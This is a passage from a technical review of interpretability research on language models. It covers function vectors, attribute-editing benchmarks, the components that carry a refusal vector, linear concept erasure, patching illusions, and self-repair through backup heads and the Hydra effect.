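Shih and colleagues first built a function vector for the sign in Q8 from five heads and multiplied it by eight. It produced the target next sign in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the rank-16 edit. The two had similar effects on the output, but the function vector does not write the stored bit directly. It was 2.2 times as long as the matching edit, its median cosine similarity with that edit was 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Later layers might still convert it into a change in the bit.

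They then tested two models that they had not fine-tuned, each on one task. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Every prompt had a correct version and a shuffled version, in which the same answers appeared next to the wrong words. They started from the shuffled prompt and intervened on the model to try to restore the right answer.

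As a reference, the experimenters replaced the final token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the effect of each single-layer intervention as a percentage of the reference effect. Both effects are shifts in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Natural scale is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled versions of a prompt.

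| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector at natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Natural difference for the same prompt, lengthened | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Average natural difference, lengthened | 61.3% | 8.5% |
| Function vector for another task | 66.5% | −2.8% |
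| Random vector | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The function vectors that worked were 77 times the natural scale in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At natural scale, both the vectors and the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect. The full-strength vectors therefore do not recreate the state that the model normally reaches at that layer when it answers correctly.

The choice of layer probably explains part of this. The heads that supplied the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the experimenters added the vectors at layers 7 and 8. At that depth, the final token may hold little information about the task, because the heads that fetch it come later. When those heads run, they read the shuffled examples, which the one-layer patch leaves unchanged. Intervening just after those heads would be a fairer test of whether function vectors resemble a natural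 state.

The last four rows of the table use vectors of the same length as the full-strength function vector, so they test whether the effect depends on direction. In Llama, only the function vector had a clear positive effect. In Qwen, three other vectors worked about as well, including one for a different task. Perhaps adding almost any structured vector of that length made Qwen rely less on the misleading examples. Shih and colleagues had picked one task and one layer for each model because steering worked well there, so the difference between Llama and Qwen may come from the tasks and not the models.

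Two further experiments narrow down what the vectors do. In the first, the experimenters added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a task state of its own, the effect should have outlasted the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By then, comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer. In the second experiment, they assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, both models usually followed the swap, but the vector's effect did not, so the vector is not a general signal for "give the correct answer".

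The Llama vector is effective and directionally specific, but there is no evidence that it sets a value that later steps use according to its meaning. There is such evidence for the rank-16 edit, but it comes from a fine-tuned model that wrote each state into its text.

### Predicting one type annotation

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2025), Lucchetti and Guha steered models on a practical programming task, type prediction. Python and TypeScript let programmers leave some variables without a type, and a language model can suggest the missing one. Lucchetti and Guha started with programs where a model predicted the right type, then renamed variables or types, or deleted other annotations, until it predicted the wrong one. None of these changes affects what the program does. In one case, renaming a variable from `config` to `__tmp0` made the model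 predict `Repository` instead of the correct type, `dict`.

The steering vector was the average difference between activations on the original and altered programs, taken at the last token before the missing type. Lucchetti and Guha computed one vector per layer and added the vectors at five neighbouring layers, which worked better than using one or three. In TypeScript, steering corrected between 50% and 60% of the errors, depending on the model, and up to 80% when the programs were altered only by renaming types. Random vectors did far worse, as did putting two worked examples in the prompt. Vectors built from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python, and vice versa.

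Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a general mechanism for predicting types, and that odd names can stop it from activating. The transfer between languages supports this. One set of vectors corrected errors across many different types, since no type appeared more than four times in each test set of 100. The vectors therefore helped the model work out the type from the program it was given, rather than pushing it toward one particular type. Since they came from subtracting altered programs from ordinary ones, they may also have worked partly by cancelling the effect of the odd names.

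The vectors gave no control over how precise the type was. Some answers counted as errors were valid but vague, such as `any`, which allows every type. Steering was much less effective where such answers were common. It could move a model from a wrong type to a right one, but not reliably from a vague type to an exact one. Although the task is narrow, these vectors change something closer to a mode of working than to a single value.

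### Changing one attribute or one carried digit

Changing an attribute to a particular value requires a vector or subspace that depends on that value. Researchers usually copy part of an activation from another prompt, as in the subspace patches described earlier. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for this, tested whether such a patch could change one attribute of a city, person or object without changing the others. For example, if a researcher copies the part of the activation for continent from a sentence about Tokyo into prompts about Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language.

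The benchmark calls the success rate on the target attribute Cause and the success rate at preserving the others Iso, and averages them:

score = ½(Cause + Iso)

By this definition, an edit that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would never change the target but would always preserve everything else. In Llama2-7B, on entities not seen in training, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to split activations into many rarely active features, scored 48.6%. Distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace so that swapping it produces the intended answer, scored 56.5%. A version that also trained the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged scored 60.1%, and 65.6% on entities seen in training but with new prompt wording.

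The best result is thus only 10 to 16 points above doing nothing. The best subspaces also covered about 160 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions (4%), far more than one direction. Larger subspaces generally changed the target more often but also disturbed the other attributes more.

Huang and colleagues found some attributes hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods they tried. Country and language changed together, as did latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. For country and language, the edit may be working correctly. If the model infers a city's language from its country, an edit that really changes the country should also change the language, and the benchmark would count that correct change as damage. This explanation does not work for latitude and longitude, because neither determines the other.

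In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by writing down the steps they think the model follows. They change one variable in that procedure and the matching part of the model, then check whether both give the same output. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its label. Suppose the right answer is the third option, labelled C, in one question and the first option, labelled Q, in another. Copying the position from the second question into the first should produce A, the label of the first question's first option, whereas copying the label should produce Q.

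Distributed alignment search separated position from label fairly well on school science questions. At the best layer, changing the position gave the predicted answer in 88% of cases in Gemma-2-2B and 84% in Llama-3.1-8B, and changing the label did so in 94% and 99%. Neither model was specially trained for the task, so the experiment is evidence that narrow edits are possible in ordinary models, at least with a trained subspace.

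The benchmark also includes the carried 1 in addition. In 17 + 25 = 42, the units produce a carry, while in 30 + 47 they don't. Replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should therefore turn 42 into 32. Mueller and colleagues got this result at most 65% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 44% of the time in Gemma-2-2B with any of the methods that select or train features.

A low score could mean that the methods missed the variable or that the model has no such variable. The second is a serious possibility because nobody trained these models to carry digits as schoolchildren do. Evidence that some models place numbers on a spiral when adding also suggests that they may use another method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods that used non-linear functions during training located variables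 substantially better. Some variables may therefore not lie in a flat subspace, although more flexible training also makes it easier to find a subspace that changes the answer by a route the model does not normally use.

### Which components carry a refusal vector

Refusal is a broad behaviour, so it is a useful comparison for the bit in Q8. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal vector affects the layers after it in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They let the vector change only some of the connections between components and held the others at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections were enough to preserve 85% of the vector's effect on the model's choice of words.

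That is still a lot of connections, about 900 of 8,790 in Gemma and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. These counts are not directly comparable to the single edge in Q8, because Cheng and colleagues counted connections between components, while Shih and colleagues counted links between token positions. But blocking any one connection would probably reduce a refusal vector's effect only slightly, whereas blocking one edge in Q8 removed nearly the whole effect.

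When Cheng and colleagues steered models with a refusal vector but held fixed which positions the attention heads read, the success of steering fell by only 8.83% on average. It fell by 64% when they held fixed the information that the heads copied, and by 45% when they removed the vector from what the MLPs receive directly. These effects overlap, so they need not add up to 100%. The refusal vector therefore works mainly by changing what heads copy and what the MLPs compute, and hardly at all by redirecting attention. Cheng and colleagues studied one behaviour and one layer per model. If the pattern is general, a computation that depends on reading from a different position, such as looking up another name in the text, might be hard to change with a vector of this kind.

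### What the successful edits required

The experimenters who changed the bit in Q8 knew which variable they were looking for and how it should behave. They needed to know this to make the edit, because flipping a bit means moving the activation one way if the sign is plus and the other way if it is minus, which a fixed vector added to every prompt cannot do. Knowing this also let them tell a changed state from a changed answer. Mueller and colleagues lacked this knowledge and had to guess the procedure. Their guess predicted the models' behaviour fairly well for multiple-choice questions but much less well for addition.

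The experimenters also knew where to intervene, because the hidden bit had its own token and they had chosen the layer on separate data before the main test. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In work on function vectors, an activation from a successful run had almost no effect when transplanted at one early layer. In RAVEL, the share of other attributes that the best method preserved for a city's country rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16.

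Training helped in two ways. Shih and colleagues trained the model, and without that training the same edit had no effect on the next state, even though the bit was perfectly readable. In the two benchmarks, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained the subspace on examples of what each swap should produce. An ordinary difference of averages involves neither kind of training. The type-prediction vectors, which were made this way, improved a whole task without selecting an answer.

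In Q8, one direction changed one narrow computation. The multiple-choice results come closest to this in an ordinary model, but they depended on trained subspaces. None of these experiments used a single direction to change a variable with a known update rule in a model that had not first learned to write that variable down.

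## Directions that can be read but are not used

In the hidden-bit experiments, a probe could read the sign perfectly in all three versions of the model, but editing the sign changed the next state in only one of them. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it or uses it along the probe's direction. Steering with a probe's direction works only if later steps respond to that direction.

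### A perfect probe on an unused direction

Suppose a layer's activations have three entries and the model must output either "is" or "are". Two plural subjects produce (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 0), and two singular subjects produce (−3, −1, 2) and (−3, −1, 0). A later step uses only the second entry and outputs "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative.

A probe that reads the first entry classifies all four subjects correctly. Removing its direction turns (3, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2), and the model still writes "are". Adding to the first entry doesn't change the output either. The model uses the information, but not along the probe's direction. The four activations alone don't show this, because the first two entries always change together. The first entry looks like the better candidate because the two groups are further apart on it.

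A model may use a direction even if ablating it doesn't change the model's output. If the later step added the first two entries together, removing the first would lower the sum for (3, 1, 2) from 4 to 1, which is still positive, so the model would still write "are". Backup pathways in later layers can also preserve the output when a direction the model uses is ablated.

The difference of averages in this example is (6, 2, 0). It works as a steering vector, because adding it to a singular activation makes the model write "are". However, most of its length comes from the first entry, which the model does not use.

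### Erasing a property

Researchers test whether a model uses a property at all by trying to remove every direction that carries it, an approach called concept erasure. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property and removes the direction the classifier uses from every activation. It then repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

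One round is rarely enough, because a classifier can separate two groups along one direction and ignore others that would also work. In the example, removing the first entry leaves the second, which the next classifier would find.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. A linear classifier could initially tell words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%. They concluded that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions.

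The large number of rounds may have more to do with how INLP chooses directions than with how the embeddings represent gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tests a simpler method, which removes only the direction between the two groups' averages. Removing this one direction hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the rest of the embedding space less. In the example, the method removes the direction (3, 1, 0), which turns both (3, 1, 2) and (−3, −1, 2) into (0, 0, 2).

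*LEACE* (2023) gives the mathematical reason. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation. If all groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score. The paper proves that no linear predictor can then achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (the type researchers normally use to train linear probes). It also proves the converse, so equal averages are both necessary and sufficient. The method changes the activations as little as possible, on average, while making the averages equal:

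h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − mean)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, the method subtracts a multiple of the difference between the average activations for each value. The multiple depends on the activation's component along another direction, which gives less weight to noisy dimensions. Even in this simple case, the best direction for measuring a property can differ from the one for changing it.

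Linear erasure leaves some information behind. After INLP reduced the linear classifier to chance, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small non-linear network that still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A transformer's MLP blocks are also non-linear networks, so they could use such information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove more of this information by using a non-linear classifier to choose the projection for each activation.

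Erasure across a whole dataset can also fail within parts of it, a problem that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies. Suppose female nurses and male engineers score +1 along some direction, while male nurses and female engineers score −1. With equal numbers in each group, men and women both average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But a person's score and job together determine their gender, so a later layer with access to both could recover it.

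### What erasure does to behaviour

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses. BERT is a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed one property at a time from its final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. In the main test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

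| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

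A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing basic part-of-speech information harmed it much more than removing random directions did. Across all the properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property affected word prediction.

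When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, removing information about basic parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%. The loss was mostly on grammatical words. In one example, the model replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell from 43% to 34%.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 destroys nearly everything, and random removal did almost as much damage. INLP also removed far more directions than linear erasure requires. For the 12 basic parts of speech, it removed 264, whereas LEACE would have removed at most 11, because the averages of 12 groups can differ along at most 11 directions. Some of the damage may therefore come from the extra directions. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this by giving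 the part of speech back to the model and retraining the output step, which brought accuracy up to 97%. This suggests that losing the part of speech could account for the damage, although the same procedure raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure.

The result also depends on the layer. With the predicted word hidden, removing phrase starts from layers 5 and 7 did reduce accuracy slightly, so the model may use that information before the final layer. Later layers can also recover a property after it is removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed the basic part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Concept scrubbing, a procedure introduced with LEACE, addresses this by erasing the property at every layer in turn. LEACE also makes smaller edits, which preserved the model's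 performance much better than other methods that gave the same protection against linear classifiers.

Even a perfect erasure would not show which direction the model uses. In the "is" and "are" example, LEACE removes the information from both entries, and the model can no longer choose the verb. The model must therefore use the information, but the result would be the same whichever entry it read.

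### A patch that opens an unused route

Patching changes one direction and leaves the rest alone, but it may not solve this problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can succeed along a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

Their toy network takes a number x and computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the output equals x. The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output, but it is dormant because it is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

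Suppose the current input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the first value alone has no effect, because nothing reads it. Patching the second alone has no effect, because it is zero in both runs. Now patch along the diagonal between them, u = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0):

1. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along u, entirely because of the disconnected first value.
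2. The patch adds 4/√2 times u, which is (2, 2, 0). Half of the change in the first value has moved into the second.
3. The new hidden values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch changed the output through the second value, which is zero in every ordinary run. The third value, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The direction still appears to carry x, because the output is exactly what the source input would produce.

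Makelov and colleagues then found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of their names, such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

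This MLP has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to train one direction in that layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the disconnected part of the MLP direction. The residual stream has no fully disconnected part, so from that direction they removed the part that three important later heads don't read. The table gives the average percentage reduction in the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

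| What they patched | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, which would be odd if the MLP normally carried the name's position. In the residual stream, the trained direction passed both tests.

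Makelov and colleagues expect this illusion to be common because it requires only a disconnected direction that varies with the property and a connected one that can change the output in the intended way. Most MLPs between a component that writes a property and one that reads it probably contain both, whether or not the MLPs take part in the task. The researchers even found an illusory direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual stream is safer, because every earlier component's contribution at that position must pass through it.

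The same mechanism may explain why fact editing can work in layers that don't appear to store the fact. In fact editing, researchers change an MLP's weights so that the model gives, say, a new location for the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues showed that in the middle layers of GPT-2-XL, these edits were nearly equivalent to interventions along one direction, and that the interventions stopped working without the direction's disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

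### Whether the illusion is real

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a direction with a disconnected part can still describe what the model does well.

Their main example is the third hidden value in the toy network, which both sides agree is the right direction. They split it into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the connected part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps 20% of the effect. The test that identified the MLP direction as an illusion would therefore count this correct direction as one too.

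However, the 20% depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length one, and Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs. Rescaling restores the full effect, making the output 5, although Wu and colleagues expected it to make the loss larger. The diagonal direction also passes the rescaled test. With a single output number, all directions that can affect the output have the same connected part after rescaling, so the test gives the same result for all of them. The toy network is therefore weak evidence for or against using this test on GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

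Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against the experiments that patch one fact into another. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer. This criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where they tested the direction on new names and sentences.

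The two groups also disagree about whether the MLP result is large enough to matter. Patching the trained MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component is important if patching it removes almost half the preference for the right name, even if that rarely changes the answer alone. Before patching, the average preference corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of it would substantially lower the odds, to about 6 to 1.

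The groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and also found that a direction in the residual stream changed 70% of answers as predicted, while one in the MLP changed only 4%. Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network's hidden values could be rotated so that the diagonal becomes the natural direction. They also accept that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, though they think this unlikely because the effect persists with random weights.

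The reply doesn't refute the result that patching can mislead, but a large disconnected part is not enough by itself to reject a direction. The failure of the whole-MLP patch is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone splits the direction. The hidden-bit edit looks sound by that standard, since replacing the whole activation had about the same effect.

Steering can use a dormant direction more easily than patching can. In the toy network, adding 2 to the second hidden value changes the output from 1 to 5 without changing the disconnected value. A probe couldn't learn anything from the second value, because it is always zero. A probe on the first value would be perfectly accurate, but it would be useless for steering because that value is disconnected from the output.

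### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers choose the property that a probe looks for. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis (PCA), search the activations for important directions without labels. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most. Some interpretability researchers argue that such methods, when applied to one layer in isolation, are likely to miss features of the model, meaning those that later computations depend on. They are likely to find features of the activations instead, which help describe the pattern the activations form.

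If a model adds two numbers, and the second is the square of the first in all its data, its activations trace a parabola. A search could find this curve, although the model would add the numbers the same way without it.

Computation also produces patterns that later layers don't use. An MLP might need ten hidden values to approximate one function, while the next layer reads only a single weighted sum of them. The other nine dimensions still vary with the input, and PCA does not favor the one that the next layer reads. The next layer's weights reveal that direction in a small network, but in a large one many such computations may overlap in the same hidden values, which makes their separate directions much harder to find.

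A search may also find features that combine information the model uses separately. Suppose a layer represents whether a verb is singular or plural and whether it is past or present, and later steps use number and tense separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe each activation with few active features. It may learn four combined features, such as "plural past", so that each verb needs one active feature instead of two. Adding the "plural past" feature to change a verb's number could then also change its tense.

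Researchers can add or remove a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This can reveal that a feature has no effect, but it is a poor way to distinguish the direction the model uses from one nearby. Luo and colleagues found that vectors only partly aligned with a steering vector can produce most of its effect. Researchers also need to know what the model should do after the edit, and they rarely have a rule that specifies this, as the update rule does for the hidden bit.

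Others object that a human-readable description is useful even if the model divides the information differently. For example, the effect of "plural" can be worked out from the effects of "plural past" and "plural present". Defenders of the argument reply that the individual hidden values also contain all the information. They say the search was meant to find the units that the model computes with, and that finding them requires information about the later computation. The objection seems reasonable for monitoring what information a model holds, but less convincing for changing one computation without affecting related ones.

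Using several layers does not necessarily solve the problem. If a block only rotates the activations, the unused parabola will appear both before and after it. Researchers can't rely on weights alone either, because weights show how values depend on one another but not what those values mean. Defenders of this argument accept that it doesn't prove activation methods must fail, and a layer's activations remain a sensible place to start.

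Gradients can add the missing information because they measure how a later quantity responds to small changes in an activation. Makelov and colleagues used them to find the direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream that most strongly shifted the later heads' attention between the two names. Patching along this direction reduced the preference for the right name by 111.5%, and its cosine similarity with the trained direction was about 0.78. Finding it required no training on the model's answers, but the experimenters had to know which heads to examine.

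Even when researchers know which direction a later step reads, adding that direction may have side effects. Suppose one step reads formality along (1, 0) and another reads hedging along (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises formality by 1 and hedging by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) also raises formality by 1 but leaves hedging unchanged. To find that vector, researchers would need to know the hedging direction too, and in a real model, the directions for everything else they wanted to keep the same.

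## Parallel and backup pathways inside the model

Even when researchers know which direction a later step reads, changing it may have little effect, because the model can reach the same result by another route. Sometimes each route supplies part of the result, sometimes either of two routes is enough by itself, and sometimes a backup contributes little until the main route fails. The normalisation before the output can also hide part of the effect of removing a component by scaling up whatever remains, even if no other component changes. Researchers often can't distinguish these cases by removing one component at a time.

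### Direct and total effect

To detect compensation, researchers compare two quantities, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define using the theory of causal inference. The direct effect of changing a component is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the normal run. The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond. If Y is the output, Z the component, z′ its new value and M all the other components, then

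direct effect = Y(Z = z′, M as in the normal run) − Y(normal run)

total effect = Y(Z = z′) − Y(normal run)

Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit of the right token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 1.2. The direct effect of the removal is −3.0 and the total effect is −1.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

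self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8

The rest of the model has made up 1.8 of the 3.0 logits, or 60%.

This is a net figure, because removing a head can also harm later components that depend on it. If later components restored 2.4 logits but lost 0.6 because their usual input was missing, measured self-repair would be 1.8. In early layers, the harm outweighs the repair. McGrath and colleagues found that removing an early layer had a large total effect although the layer had almost no direct effect. The measure is therefore most useful for later layers, where fewer components depend on the one removed.

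### Routes that add up and routes that are each enough

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use logic gates to describe how routes can combine. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, an OR gate needs only one of them, and an AND gate needs them all. The table applies these gates to two routes, A and B, that together contribute 3 logits. The last row adds a backup, which ablation cannot distinguish from an OR gate.

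| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | B in the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 2 and B adds 1 (ADDER) | 2 | 1 | 3 | active |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 3 | active |
| Both are needed (AND) | 3 | 3 | 3 | active |
| B is a complete backup for A | 0 | 0 | 3 | inactive |

To identify a backup, researchers also have to measure B's own output with and without A.

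Most methods for finding a circuit, the part of a model that carries out a task, start from a normal run and corrupt one connection at a time. When two connections act like the inputs to an OR gate, either one is enough to produce the output, so both look unnecessary on this test. A search that discards such a connection before testing the next drops whichever input it tests first and keeps the other.

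The opposite search, which restores one connection at a time in a corrupted run, finds both inputs to an OR gate but neither input to an AND gate. Chen and colleagues run both searches and assign a connection to an AND gate if only the corrupting search finds it, to an OR gate if only the restoring search finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

They tried this on GPT-2 Small with the name task described earlier, where the model must choose the correct name from two. The inputs to an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This makes sense if OR gates connect interchangeable copies and AND gates combine different kinds of information. The ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the OR and AND gates.

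As a check, Chen and colleagues removed one or two inputs from each gate. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect, and removing two inputs to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. The check is partly circular, because they had used similar interventions to classify the connections. The number of gates of each type also depended heavily on the search method, so the results don't show how common OR gates are.

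### Facts that several routes supply

In 2024, Chughtai and colleagues reported that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some mechanisms respond to the subject and raise the logits of things associated with the Colosseum, while others respond to the word "country" and raise the logits of many countries. Each mechanism may be too weak or too unspecific to produce the answer alone, but both kinds raise the logit of "Italy".

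Suppose the subject route adds 2 to both "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation route adds 2 to both "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then totals 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" total 2 each. Without the subject route, "Italy" would tie with "Spain", and without the relation route, it would tie with "Rome". The model needs both routes for a clear answer here, so having several routes doesn't always make a model robust.

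Parallel routes weaken a targeted edit when they carry the same information. If three subject routes each add 1 to the score for "Italy", and an edit makes one of them add 1 to "France" instead, "Italy" still leads 2 to 1. The edit works on its own route but doesn't change the model's answer.

Fact editing has a related problem. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt, then restore the original activations at one place at a time to see where the fact comes back. In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether those places are good ones to edit. They found that tracing results gave essentially no guidance about which MLP layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. The choice of layer alone predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

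Redundancy may explain part of this. Tracing finds a place where restoring information is enough to recover the original answer, whereas an edit has to produce a new answer strong enough to override the original. A layer that plays little part in recalling the fact could still override it, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. The dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues found are another possible explanation, compatible with the first.

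### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first described self-repair in GPT-2 Small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output in the name task. When they replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the model still performed the task well because other heads compensated. They called eight of the compensating heads backup name movers.

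Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal and measured how much the backups contributed. Removing the three name movers reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the experimenters also held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. This is only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backups had gained, so something else probably made up the rest.

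McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with the same layer's output from other prompts, then measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked first.

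In examples from "The Hydra Effect", removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper names this effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less after an attention layer was removed. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logits.

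By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs rather than from another attention layer taking over the work. The model mostly stopped counteracting a contribution that was no longer there.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested several model families on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They removed individual heads by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, so it also occurs outside artificial tasks, but on average the repair was incomplete.

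The amount of compensation also varied a lot around the average. The rest of the model might replace little of a head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much removing the head would change the output. A figure such as 70%, which is an average over a particular set of prompts, is therefore a poor guide to what happens on any one of them.

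### Erasure and normalisation

Rushing and Nanda use the term anti-erasure for the response McGrath and colleagues saw in the MLPs. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2.1. If someone removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.9. The 2.1 logits of self-repair come from the neuron no longer cancelling part of the head's output.

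A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. Rushing and Nanda removed one late head in Llama-7B and examined the final MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The most helpful neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out.

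Attention heads can play the same role. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a token that the model is already about to predict. If a head that promotes the token disappears, they have less to suppress. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate this effect from the others with an exact sum:

H = D − R − B − N

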